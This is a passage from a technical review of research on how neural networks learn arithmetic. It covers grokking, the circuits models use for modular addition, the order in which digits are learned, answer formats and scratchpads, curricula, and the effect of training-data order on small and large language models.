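The delay is longer when the network has less training data. When a network trained on 25 to 30% of the entries in a table for combining permutations, removing one percentage point of the entries raised the median time to success by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make training take five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, test accuracy followed training accuracy more closely.

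Whether grokking occurs also depends on training settings. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images and language, where it does not normally occur, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. The size of the initial weights is one setting that can produce or eliminate it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Grokking is a poor model of how language models learn sums in pretraining because it comes from going over a small dataset thousands of times, while a language model sees most of its text once or a few times.

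### A circuit that forms before accuracy rises

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and found that it added by rotating around a circle. On a clock, adding five hours to 9 o'clock means turning 150° from 270°. That gives 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network did the same with 113 positions on the circle.

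It used several such circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk / 113. The network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of their angles and combines them with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb).

It then scores each possible answer c roughly as

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113).

Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. With k = 1 alone, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

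When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output, performance fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved it. They then used the finished circuit to examine earlier checkpoints with two measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss removes them and tests the network on its training data, so it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers. Training went through three phases, counted here in epochs, or passes through the training data:

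| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Ordinary test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The circuit had formed before test accuracy rose. Nanda and colleagues propose that weight decay then removed the memorised answers, since the circuit could do the same job with smaller weights. This may not explain Power and colleagues' division example, which had no weight decay, although the noise from training on small batches may have had a similar effect.

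Both measures require the five frequencies, which nobody knew until training was over. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically work out the finished mechanism and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. The measures are much more informative than edit distance because they track the computation itself, but they are also weak forecasting tools, as edit distance is.

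### Hidden progress without memorisation

A network can also make hidden progress when it has nothing to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on random strings of bits, with new strings at every step. The networks were trained to predict whether an odd number of three particular bits were 1, and had to learn which three mattered. With strings of 50 bits, for example, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Finding two of the right bits doesn't improve accuracy, because the third changes the answer half the time.

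Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for most of training and then rose quickly to 100%. Training was probably not a blind search for the right bits, although the sudden rise resembles one. Blind search sometimes succeeds early by luck, and in a million runs Barak and colleagues saw no network finish much sooner than the median.

Their analysis shows that updates for the bits that matter can differ slightly from updates for the irrelevant ones from the first step, and that training gradually amplifies the difference. They could see this during the plateau, when the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value kept growing while loss and accuracy hardly changed. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that saw their training data only once. Useful internal features built up gradually before the model suddenly mastered the whole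 task.

The parity experiments also show why a sudden improvement during training is little evidence about how network size affects learning. Wider networks learned sooner, but beyond a certain point extra width made almost no difference. Even networks with one specially designed neuron could learn the task. Learning parity doesn't always involve a sudden improvement, since the error fell steadily from the start in two of the 15 main set-ups.

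### Addition, one digit at a time

Researchers can track the parts of ordinary addition separately. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (January 2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, and measured the error on each digit of the answer. Their main model had 10.6 million parameters and was trained on a million examples.

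The models learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, whereas children start with the units. The tens took about 25,000 steps and the units about 40,000. Until the model learned a lower digit, its error on that digit stayed near 90%, the rate expected from random guessing. Writing the answer backwards, with the units first, slowed training and did not change the learning order.

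Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues explain the order in which the model learns the digits by how much each input digit helps to predict each output digit. If one of the four numbers starts with 9, the total is likely to be larger, so that digit helps to predict the thousands digit. But if one number ends in 9, the total is still equally likely to end in any digit, because the other three numbers are random. They prove that single input digits partly predict the lower digits of the total once the carry out of the column is known. Learning the higher digits seems to give the model information about these carries.

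To test this, they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. In the backwards format, the model still had not learned any of the lower digits after hundreds of thousands of steps. It also failed to learn them when the answers were correct but training ignored errors in the thousands digit, so the random labels were not the cause. Randomising the units digit did not stop the model from learning the other digits.

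In the normal format, a model trained with random hundreds digits still learned the tens and units, but took about five times as long. The top-down order held with other random seeds, in a 100-million-parameter model, and in a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Pythia model. However, models using two other ways of encoding position had still not learned the units after two million steps.

When multiplying a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the models learned the product's units digit, which depends on only two input digits, early in training. Meanwhile, they learned the other digits in order from the highest down.

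These models were in effect estimating the answer more and more closely. Early in training, their errors on four-number sums were in the hundreds. By about 60,000 steps in the backwards format, the errors were mostly below 20. This makes it more plausible that GPT-3's smaller versions were estimating too, although nobody has checked their answers digit by digit over the course of training.

An invented example shows how learning of this kind looks under different scores. Suppose that a model learns the four digits of an answer one after another, each within a short time, and that it guesses the digits it hasn't learned, with a 10% chance of getting each one right:

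| Digits learned | Average digit accuracy | Average number of wrong digits | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3.6 | 0.01% |
| Thousands | 32.5% | 2.7 | 0.1% |
| Thousands and hundreds | 55% | 1.8 | 1% |
| All but the units | 77.5% | 0.9 | 10% |
| All four | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Average digit accuracy rises in four equal steps. Exact match is still only 1% when the model has learned half the digits, and nine-tenths of its rise comes when the model learns the last digit. Exact-match scoring exaggerates the final jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, but accuracy still rises in steps under partial credit because the model learns each digit suddenly.

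Continuous measures from the real experiment support this. The drops in digit error coincided with sharp drops in training loss and with changes in how strongly the model's output probabilities depended on the input digits.

### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

If sums of many lengths and kinds each had steps at different times, their average could look smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models' smooth loss curves arise in this way. They suppose that what a network learns consists of separate skills, or "quanta", each of which it has either learned or not. Predicting text requires some skills far more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. Suppose that the share of examples requiring the k-th skill is

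p(k) ∝ k^−(α + 1),

and that every skill reduces the loss on its own examples by the same amount. After n skills, the loss that remains above the floor comes from the skills still to learn:

L(n) − L∞ ∝ sum of p(k) over all k > n ≈ constant × n^−α.

This is a power law, like the measured curves. Each new skill reduces the total loss only slightly. With α = 0.4, the 101st skill removes only about 0.4% of the remaining loss, even though the model goes from failing the examples that need it to solving them.

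The model also predicts how the exponents for size and data are related. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and loss falls with size as N^−α. If a network must see a skill τ times to learn it, the rarest skill it can learn from D examples satisfies D × p(n) = τ. Then n grows as D^(1/(α + 1)), and loss falls with data as D^(−α/(α + 1)).

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 parity problems at once, with frequencies that followed a power law. The networks learned each problem abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that abrupt learning of individual skills can produce a smooth loss curve. But the researchers built the separate skills and the power law into the data, so the experiment doesn't show that language models learn this way.

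The evidence from language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of text. The loss dropped at one particular size for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes, which they attribute to predictions that use several skills. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since enough small skills could account for any smooth curve.

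The exponents test the theory more strictly, because it requires the exponent for data to be smaller than the one for size. In Qin and colleagues' fit, described earlier, the exponent is 0.283 for size and 0.435 for data, while the theory predicts 0.22 for data. This is only one uncertain fit, but *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also concludes that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper's own "Domino" model gives equal exponents for size and steps, which seems closer to published results, but it is also only a partial description.

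Frequency and usefulness also can't explain the order in which the models learned the digits, but dependence between skills can. The models learned the units digit last, even though every four-digit answer contains both a thousands digit and a units digit, so both skills come up equally often. Learning the units digit would also reduce the loss more, because it has ten possible values and the thousands digit has only four.

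*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent findings on both points. One study sorted a language model's training examples into groups and found sudden improvements that didn't show up in the average loss, as the theory predicts. Another found that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A theory of separate skills may therefore still be right, but it would need to include how the skills depend on each other. Finding a narrow skill that improves gradually during training and can't be split into parts that improve suddenly would be strong evidence against it.

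### What trained models compute when they add

Large language models seem to do arithmetic in a messier way than the modular-addition network, which learned one compact algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B answers short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer's probability changed. A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and the middle and later layers then produce the answer.

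In each of those layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to give correct answers. Most respond to a simple pattern. For example, one activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. Others activate when an input falls in a certain range or when both inputs share a property, such as being odd. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind and call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

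Several weak rules can combine to give an exact answer, so no single neuron has to carry out the whole calculation. For 226 − 68, a rule that narrows the result to 150 through 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule for the last digit would reduce these to 158, 168 and 178, and a second, overlapping range could then pick out 158.

Nikankin and colleagues found similar results in Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They also traced the rules through training and found that rules of this kind already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic early on, then gradually came to resemble the final set. This suggests that models accumulate many partial rules rather than learning a single algorithm all at once. It might also help explain why GPT-J's accuracy differed so much between neighbouring numbers such as 23 and 24.

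The two kinds of mechanism overlap, since a rule about last digits repeats every ten numbers, much like the circles in modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues think the bag of heuristics includes such repeating features, which other researchers have found in language models. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues cite another study in which one mechanism estimated the size of a sum while another computed its last digit.

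These findings all concern short problems that the models answered correctly in a single token. They don't show how a model adds 100-digit numbers by writing out each step, where the text contains a real procedure.

### Stages of learning in recent small models

Some skills appear suddenly and others gradually, even within the same run. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied a four-layer transformer trained on algebra problems whose symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next, so the model had to infer their meaning from about 200 solved examples. It first learned where the punctuation goes, then which symbols belong together, and then, abruptly, how to copy answers from earlier in the sequence. After that, it gradually got better at recognising the element that leaves others unchanged, as zero does in addition, and at ruling out impossible answers.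 It learned to combine several facts last, and never did so reliably.

The skills appeared in the same order across random seeds, although the seed can determine whether a network learns a skill at all. Todd and colleagues tracked the individual skills mainly by accuracy, which could exaggerate the jumps. But the early stages also appeared as sharp drops in training loss, a continuous measure.

Learning a new skill can temporarily make a model worse at an old one. When Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues trained models to compare four-digit numbers, the models first learned to compare the thousands digits. Around step 200, as they learned to answer "equal", they got worse at pairs such as 9157 and 1157, which differ only in the thousands digit, but they later recovered. This evidence is all from error rates, so it doesn't show how much the underlying probabilities changed.

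In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) relied more on continuous statistics, but studied spelling rather than arithmetic. Their 3.6-million-parameter model learned to write Shakespeare-like text one letter at a time. Measures such as average word length shifted abruptly early in training, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. But researchers have many statistics to choose from, and can find one that changes abruptly as easily as one that changes smoothly.

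The most useful of these studies for multi-step arithmetic is *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (Lumbantobing and Situngkir, 2026), which trained an 86-million-parameter model on 90,000 problems worked out step by step in Indonesian, with numbers of up to three digits. Accuracy stayed below 10% in the first phase of training, rose to about 60% in the second, and eventually passed 80%.

The model had learned the procedure before accuracy rose. Lumbantobing and Situngkir blocked its access to earlier steps in its own working and measured the change in loss, a continuous measure. Even in the first phase, blocking a step that the next calculation needed raised the loss more than blocking an irrelevant one. The model was putting the right steps in the right order but getting many of the small sums wrong.

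During the second phase, those small errors became steadily rarer, and the model's preference for the correct digit over other digits, another continuous measure, grew stronger. If a solution took ten small sums, raising the accuracy of each from 79% to 95% would raise the share of correct final answers from about 9% to 60%. This model's accuracy therefore seems to have risen steeply because the steps of a procedure it had already learned gradually became more reliable.

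## Do the format and order of examples decide what small models learn?

Lumbantobing and Situngkir trained a model with about 1/2,000 as many parameters as the largest GPT-3, yet it solves over 80% of its arithmetic problems, which raises the question of how far careful training can replace scale. Researchers who train small models from scratch choose all the training data, so they can change how they write the answers, which difficulties they include and how often, or the order of the examples. Many studies change two of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one helped. To isolate the effect of order, a researcher has to train one model on the examples in the chosen order and another on the same examples in random order.

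### Writing the units first

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained NanoGPT, a small open model with six layers and 10.6 million parameters, on sums of up to three digits and nothing else. They wrote the sums in four formats, none of which involved a planned order:

| Format | What the model writes for 128 + 367 | Examples needed to learn addition |
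|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | about 87% accuracy with 10,000 |
| Reversed | 594 | more than 4,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | the digit and carry for each column, then 495 | 2,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | every step in full, then 495 | 1,000 |

The 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 is about 250 times as large as NanoGPT, yet it got less than 1% of three-digit sums right. The comparison favors NanoGPT, which had to learn only one task, while GPT-3 had to learn addition from general text. The comparison still shows that three-digit addition does not need a large network.

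Reversing the answer's digits helps because the model can then work out each carry before writing the digit that depends on it. For 478 + 226 = 704, the model writes 4, then 0, then 7. Each digit depends only on the two digits in its column and the incoming carry, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases to learn.

The model never writes the carry down, but it can work it out from the previous column. If the two digits there add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there isn't. If they add up to 9, there is a carry only when the digit just written is 0, as in the tens column here, where 7 + 2 = 9 and the model has written 0.

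Reversing the digits of the answer doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues found that it could lower accuracy when they fine-tuned models that had already learned the normal way of writing sums. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues found that rearranging the answer's digits doesn't necessarily change which digits a model learns first.

As an alternative to reversing the answer's digits, Lumbantobing and Situngkir used an Indonesian teaching method called GASING, which works from left to right and corrects earlier digits in its written steps. For 478 + 226, the method starts with 4 + 2 = 6 and 7 + 2 = 9, giving 69. The units add up to 14, so it writes 4 and adds 1 to the 9. That makes 10, so the 9 becomes 0 and the 6 becomes 7, giving 704. The model writes the final answer in the normal order, after it has written out all the carrying.

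For multiplication, reversing the digits of the answer helps little unless the numbers are also padded to a fixed length. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model on 300,000 products of numbers with up to five digits. The model got 1% of five-digit by five-digit products right with ordinary formatting and 2% with reversed answers. Padding every number with zeros, so that each digit always had the same position, raised accuracy to 59%, and combining padding with reversal raised it to 100%. With both changes, a model trained on numbers of up to 15 digits was at least 99% accurate at multiplying numbers of up to 12 digits, without writing out any steps.

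### A sharp rise with more examples

With the digits of each answer reversed, NanoGPT went from being unable to add to adding almost perfectly as its training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 examples. The model's size stayed the same, so this is a threshold in the amount of data alone. Lee and colleagues compare it to matrix completion, in which an algorithm fills in a table's missing entries from the known ones.

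In an addition table, the entry in row i and column j is i + j. Mathematically, the table has rank 2, which means that all its rows are combinations of just two rows. As a result, any block of three rows and three columns has a determinant of zero, and eight of its entries are usually enough to find the ninth. Take the first three rows and columns, with 3 + 3 missing:

2  3  4
3  4  5
4  5  x

The determinant is 2(4x − 25) − 3(3x − 20) + 4(15 − 16) = 6 − x. Setting it to zero gives x = 6.

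Each new entry in a table of sums helps to fill in others. If too few entries are known at the start, the process soon stalls, but with somewhat more it can fill the whole table. The number of known entries needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows, while the size of the table grows with the square of that number. Lee and colleagues gave the same random selection of two-digit sums to NanoGPT and to an algorithm that fills in missing table entries. Both became nearly perfect with about 1,500 of the 10,000 possible sums.

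Despite the striking match, the network can't simply be completing a table, because matrix completion can't recover a row with no known entries, and NanoGPT could add numbers it had never seen. After training with reversed answers on data that left out 500 of the 1,000 possible numbers, it got essentially every sum with those numbers right. But when the training data had no 5s in the units place, its accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66%, which suggests that it had learned about digits in columns rather than whole numbers.

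The comparison also can't explain the effect of format, because the table is the same whether the answer is written as 495 or reversed as 594. But it does show that accuracy can rise sharply because of the structure of addition, even when the size of the learner stays the same.

### Steps that a small model can follow

The detailed scratchpad needed the fewest examples, but it uses roughly 280 characters to add 128 and 367, compared with 13 in the reversed format. A thousand detailed examples therefore contain about five times as much text as 4,000 reversed ones. Reversal may be the better choice if the aim is to reduce training compute rather than the number of examples.

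Lee and colleagues also tested whether the steps have to be correct. They replaced the digits and carries in the simplified scratchpad with random ones but kept the final answers right. The model still reached full accuracy, but it needed more examples than it did with correct steps.

The choice of steps matters too. For subtraction, Lee and colleagues compared two scratchpads that handle negative results differently. In one, the model subtracts column by column and corrects the result at the end. In the other, it first identifies the larger number and swaps the two if necessary, as a person would. The second method did considerably worse, and most of its errors came from picking the wrong number as the larger one, while the individual subtractions were usually right.

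*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) reports a similar weak step in multiplication. The model has 10.6 million parameters, excluding about 39 million for its vocabulary, and its scratchpad splits a multiplication into partial products. For 983 × 43, it correctly worked out 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9, but when it had to add all six in one step, it wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. The model could add two numbers of up to three digits almost perfectly, so adding the partial products one at a time might fix this, but Kasliwal has not tried it.

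A skill learned in one format may not carry over to another. Shen and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a student asks a teacher to add two numbers, a dataset that included few four- and five-digit sums. The model got 13% of five-digit sums right in conversation. Adding 120,000 bare sums to the training data made it 98% accurate on bare five-digit sums, but its accuracy in conversation barely changed, at 12%. The model had apparently learned to find digits by their position in the text, which is fixed in bare sums but varies in conversation. Putting random spaces between the numbers in the bare sums raised its accuracy in conversation to 82%. This limits how far the small-model results apply to large language models, which are trained on sums in all kinds of text.

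### Easy cases in the mix

Random sampling produces very few easy sums. If both numbers are drawn at random from 0 to 999, only one sum in 10,000 has two one-digit numbers. Lee and colleagues therefore built a balanced set of 10,000 examples, with all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums. They also made sums with zero, one, two and three carries about equally common. The model did fairly badly even on two-digit sums when trained on random samples, and the balanced set improved its accuracy on all types of sums.

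Shen and colleagues measured the value of easy cases more directly. They trained models on products of numbers with up to 10 digits, using padding and reversed answers, and varied how often a factor had just one digit. The total stayed at 300,000 examples, so fewer easy cases meant more hard ones. These are the results for three of the lengths they tested:

| Factors with one digit | Problems with at least one such factor | 2 × 2 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 10 × 10 digits |
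|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 4.3% | 8.3% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 2.2% | 4.3% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| 0% | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper labels the last three mixtures 0.4, 0.2 and 0. These are sampling weights, relative to a weight of 1 for each of the other nine lengths, so a label of 0.4 means 0.4 / 9.4, or about 4.3% of factors.)

Reducing the share from 10% to 4.3% did no harm, but when it was halved again, the model could no longer multiply long numbers. Without any one-digit factors, the model couldn't reliably multiply even two-digit numbers, although it saw more of those than before. Long multiplication involves multiplying by single digits, and the model seems unable to learn it without seeing that step on its own. Each figure comes from 100 test problems, but a fall from 97% to 0% is too large to be due to chance in the choice of problems. Another random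 seed might change the share at which accuracy collapses.

Accuracy depends on more than the share of easy cases. When Shen and colleagues extended the range to 20 digits, 5% of factors still had one digit, but the model got only 2% of five-digit by five-digit products right. The same number of examples, 300,000, now had to cover 400 combinations of factor lengths instead of 100.

Easy examples help more when their format shows how they relate to hard ones. In a version without padding, Shen and colleagues replaced the second factor in a third of the examples with its last digit, and accuracy on five-digit by five-digit products rose from 2% to 17%. When they instead showed both factors in full, with a new symbol meaning "multiply by the last digit only", accuracy rose to 98%, even though the calculation was the same. The method still failed on six-digit by six-digit products when they extended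 the range to six digits, so it can't replace padding.

### Curricula that change more than the order

The idea of teaching networks easy arithmetic first is older than large language models. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, worked with a network that applies the same layers more times to longer inputs. They wanted it to multiply decimal numbers much longer than those in its training data. Some of their networks learned multiplication in base 2 first, then in base 4 or 5, and finally in base 10. The number of filters measures the size of the network:

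| Bases, in order | 128 filters | 256 filters | 512 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | fails | fails | struggles |
| 2, then 10 | fails | struggles | struggles |
| 2, then 5, then 10 | struggles | works | works |
| 2, then 4, then 10 | works | works | works |

With the best curriculum, the smallest network learned a task that the largest one struggled to learn from decimal numbers alone. This is clear evidence that training design can replace scale on one task. But the curriculum added binary and base-4 problems that the decimal-only networks never saw, so this comparison doesn't show whether the order of the problems mattered. To test that, Price and colleagues would have needed to train a network on the same problems from all three bases, mixed at random.

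They came closer to such a test with products of three binary numbers. Networks trained only on these products didn't even learn their training examples. Networks trained first on products of two numbers and then on products of three learned the training examples but failed completely on longer ones. Varying the number of factors at random throughout training worked best, but this mix also included products of more than three numbers, so order wasn't its only difference from the staged training.

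Kasliwal's study has the same problem. The headline result is that division accuracy rose from 4% to 60%, after a change in both the written steps and the order of training. The old steps involved guessing large multiples of the divisor. The new ones follow school long division. For 3,024 ÷ 6, the model divides 30 by 6 to get 5, brings down the 2 and gets 0, then brings down the 4 and gets 24 ÷ 6 = 4, so the answer is 504. The new curriculum had four stages, starting with addition and subtraction and ending with long division mixed with the other operations. Kasliwal tested a standard model and a mixture-of-experts model on 25 division problems each:

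| Division steps | Training | Standard model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing multiples | not staged | 8% | 8% |
| Guessing multiples | staged | 4% | 20% |
| Digit by digit | staged | 56% | 60% |
| Digit by digit | not staged | not tested | not tested |

The 4% and the 60% come from different models, although the gain is large in both. The second row shows that the old steps still gave poor results with staging, though that curriculum also differed from the later one. The missing last row would show whether the new steps work without staging, which Kasliwal leaves to future work. Better steps probably account for most of the gain, since they have helped so much elsewhere without a curriculum.

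The result was more mixed in a larger test, where the standard model solved 86.7% of 300 problems with a one-digit divisor but only 9.4% of 700 with a two-digit divisor. The one clear effect of order was harmful. When training continued past the last stage, the data file started again from the beginning, with only addition and subtraction, and the standard model's accuracy with one-digit divisors fell from 86.7% to zero.

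*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) compares training 117-million-parameter models with and without a curriculum. In the curriculum, models started with the easiest problems and moved on once they did well enough, with a preview of harder problems along the way. Answers were scored by roughly the fraction of 15 significant digits that were right before the first error. The curriculum raised the multiplication score from 0.48 to 0.89 for models that read one digit at a time, and from 0.39 to 0.99 for models that read each number as a single token made of binary digits.

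These gains are large, but part of them may come from the mix of difficulties, because the curriculum also gave the models more practice at the levels where they were doing badly. The gain also depended on the format. With an encoding that represents numbers as waves, which makes multiplication hard to compute, the score rose only from 0.29 to 0.30.

Another kind of curriculum changes the format during training. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) started with models that wrote out their steps, then gradually removed the steps during fine-tuning. GPT-2 Small, the same size as Shen and colleagues' model, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy while writing only the answer. Ordinary training on answers alone failed beyond four digits by four, but those models never saw the written steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect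 of order. Shen and colleagues had also reached 12 digits by 12 without written steps, using only padding and reversal, so gradual removal isn't the only way to get a small model to do long multiplication internally.

Some methods only work if the examples go from easy to hard. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Cai and colleagues had models answer problems slightly harder than those they had trained on, then trained them on their own answers and repeated the process. Models that started with sums of up to 10 digits eventually added 100-digit numbers. The order can't be random, because a model can't produce useful answers to 50-digit sums until it can add slightly shorter numbers. The result is a considerable achievement, since small models usually fail just beyond their training lengths. Kasliwal's model, for example,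 got none of the 486 four-digit sums right after training on up to three digits. When a program can supply correct answers at every length, though, a researcher can include long sums from the start.

### The same examples in a different order

The strictest test of order comes from modular addition, the task used in the grokking experiments, in which sums wrap around as on a clock. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) used 9,973 numbers and trained networks on 0.3% of the possible sums, or about 300,000 examples. Every network saw the same examples the same number of times. When the examples were reshuffled before each pass through the data, as is standard, test accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. Two networks that kept the same order in every pass reached 99.5%, one after 487 passes and the other after 659.

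This gain clearly survives the control, but it doesn't support teaching easy problems first. LeDoux produced one of the two successful orders by shuffling the examples once and then keeping that order. Both orders were repeated, but they didn't share a progression from easy to hard. A third fixed order, designed to work against learning, prevented it altogether.

LeDoux's explanation is that each update changes the network slightly, and so changes what it learns from the next batch of examples. If a network trains on batch A and then on batch B, the gradient it gets from B is approximately

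∇L_B − η × H_B × ∇L_A,

where ∇L_A and ∇L_B are the gradients of the loss on the two batches before the update, η is the learning rate, and H_B measures how the gradient on B changes as the parameters move. The second term depends on which batch came first. With fresh shuffles, these terms point in different directions and largely cancel. With a fixed order they can add up. Over 10,000 steps, terms of equal size that all point the same way would add up to 10,000 times one term, while random ones would typically add up to about 100 times.

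This mechanism needs many passes through a small dataset, so, like grokking, it probably matters little in the pretraining of language models.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) also proved mathematically that starting with easy examples can help, in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*. They studied parity, the task on which Barak and colleagues had found hidden progress. An input is a list of d values, each either +1 or −1, and the network has to learn the product of k of them without being told which ones. Most inputs are "dense", with about half their values negative, and a small fraction are "sparse", with mostly positive values. In the curriculum, the network trains on the sparse inputs first and then on the whole set.

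Sparse inputs help because they show which values matter. If the average value in a sparse input is μ, the correlation between a single value and the right answer is μ^(k−1) when the value belongs to the product and μ^(k+1) when it doesn't. With μ = 0.9 and k = 6, these are 0.59 and 0.48, a difference that training can detect. In a dense input, μ is zero, so both correlations are zero and don't distinguish the values that matter.

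Abbe and colleagues prove that when sparse inputs are rare enough, a two-layer network trained with the curriculum can learn the task in a number of steps roughly proportional to d. Without the curriculum, a network of similar size needs at least on the order of d² steps, whatever its depth. For d = 100, that is about 100 steps versus 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The d² minimum was proved for training with added noise, and the curriculum result for training the two layers separately.

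Both networks draw on the same dataset, but in a limited number of steps they see different examples. "Rare enough" here means less than one input in d⁴, or one in 100 million when d = 100. A network trained on inputs drawn at random would see almost no sparse ones in a short run, while the curriculum selects them and uses them first. The theorem is therefore partly about which examples a network sees before training ends, and it doesn't count the computation needed to search a huge dataset for the sparse ones.

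None of the easy-to-hard curricula for ordinary arithmetic described here has been shown to beat training on exactly the same examples in random order. The gains from reversed digits, padding, better steps and a supply of easy cases don't need that comparison, because they didn't depend on a planned order. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) made a version of this comparison in general language-model pretraining. It took the data that three curricula had used up to their best checkpoints, shuffled it and trained again, and the models trained on the ordered data still did better.

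## Does the order of training data matter for large models?

Developers of large models can order training data at three stages. In pretraining, they can sort trillions of tokens of general text. In mid-training, a late stage of pretraining, they switch to a mix with more mathematics and code. In post-training, which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, they can sort problems by difficulty. Mathematics scores often rise by tens of points in mid-training, while sorting examples in the other two stages has changed them little. But mid-training changes the content of the data as well as its order, so its gains aren't necessarily due to order.

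### Sorting text in pretraining

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (January 2026), Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia models from scratch on the same 300 billion tokens in four orders. They cut the text into samples of 2,048 tokens and either shuffled these or sorted them by one of three measures: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, on all four orders, and a 1-billion-parameter model on just the shuffled order and the one sorted by verb variety.

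To see whether order changes the course of learning, they computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a hidden Markov model to them. This model groups checkpoints into a few states and estimates how training moves between them. Training passed through the same states under all four orders, and only the time spent in each state differed. They fitted the hidden Markov model only to the 14-million-parameter runs, so larger models might behave differently.

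Data order affected performance less in larger models. Late in the long runs, the loss of small models trained on shuffled text began to rise again, and a few directions came to dominate their output layers. Sorting the text largely prevented this, but the problem was already slight at 410 million parameters. On one grammar test, models trained on text sorted by verbs scored 19 points higher than models trained on randomly ordered text at 31 million parameters, but 1.5 points lower at 410 million. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on another grammar test by 14 points on average. None of the tests covers mathematics, where Pythia models of these sizes would score close to zero anyway.

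*ZGCM-1* (September 2026) reports that lexical complexity, a vocabulary-based measure that takes little compute, is a poor guide to the difficulty of mathematics and code. The team wanted to use it to sort the first trillion training tokens for an open 7-billion-parameter model. Among 55,743 mathematical documents, a one-line statement that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) ranked in the top three for complexity, while a hard programming puzzle about joining pairs of cells with the shortest non-crossing lines ranked among the 63 simplest. The team therefore sorted only the general text and mixed in shuffled mathematics and code.

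In a trial that trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each, this sorted schedule lowered the loss on mathematics from 0.97 to 0.94 bits per byte, or about 3%, compared with fully random order. Loss on three general benchmarks rose by 0.03 to 0.09. The gain on mathematics may come from the text around it, or from the removal of garbled documents, which the team did only for the sorted run. With one run per schedule, it may also be chance. It can't come from learning easy mathematics first, because both runs used the mathematics in random order.

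### How much mid-training adds

OLMo 2, a family of open models from Ai2, provides the clearest before-and-after scores. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives these results on GSM8K:

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Before mid-training | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 trillion | 3.3% | 43.8% |
| 7 billion | 4 trillion | 24.1% | 67.5% |
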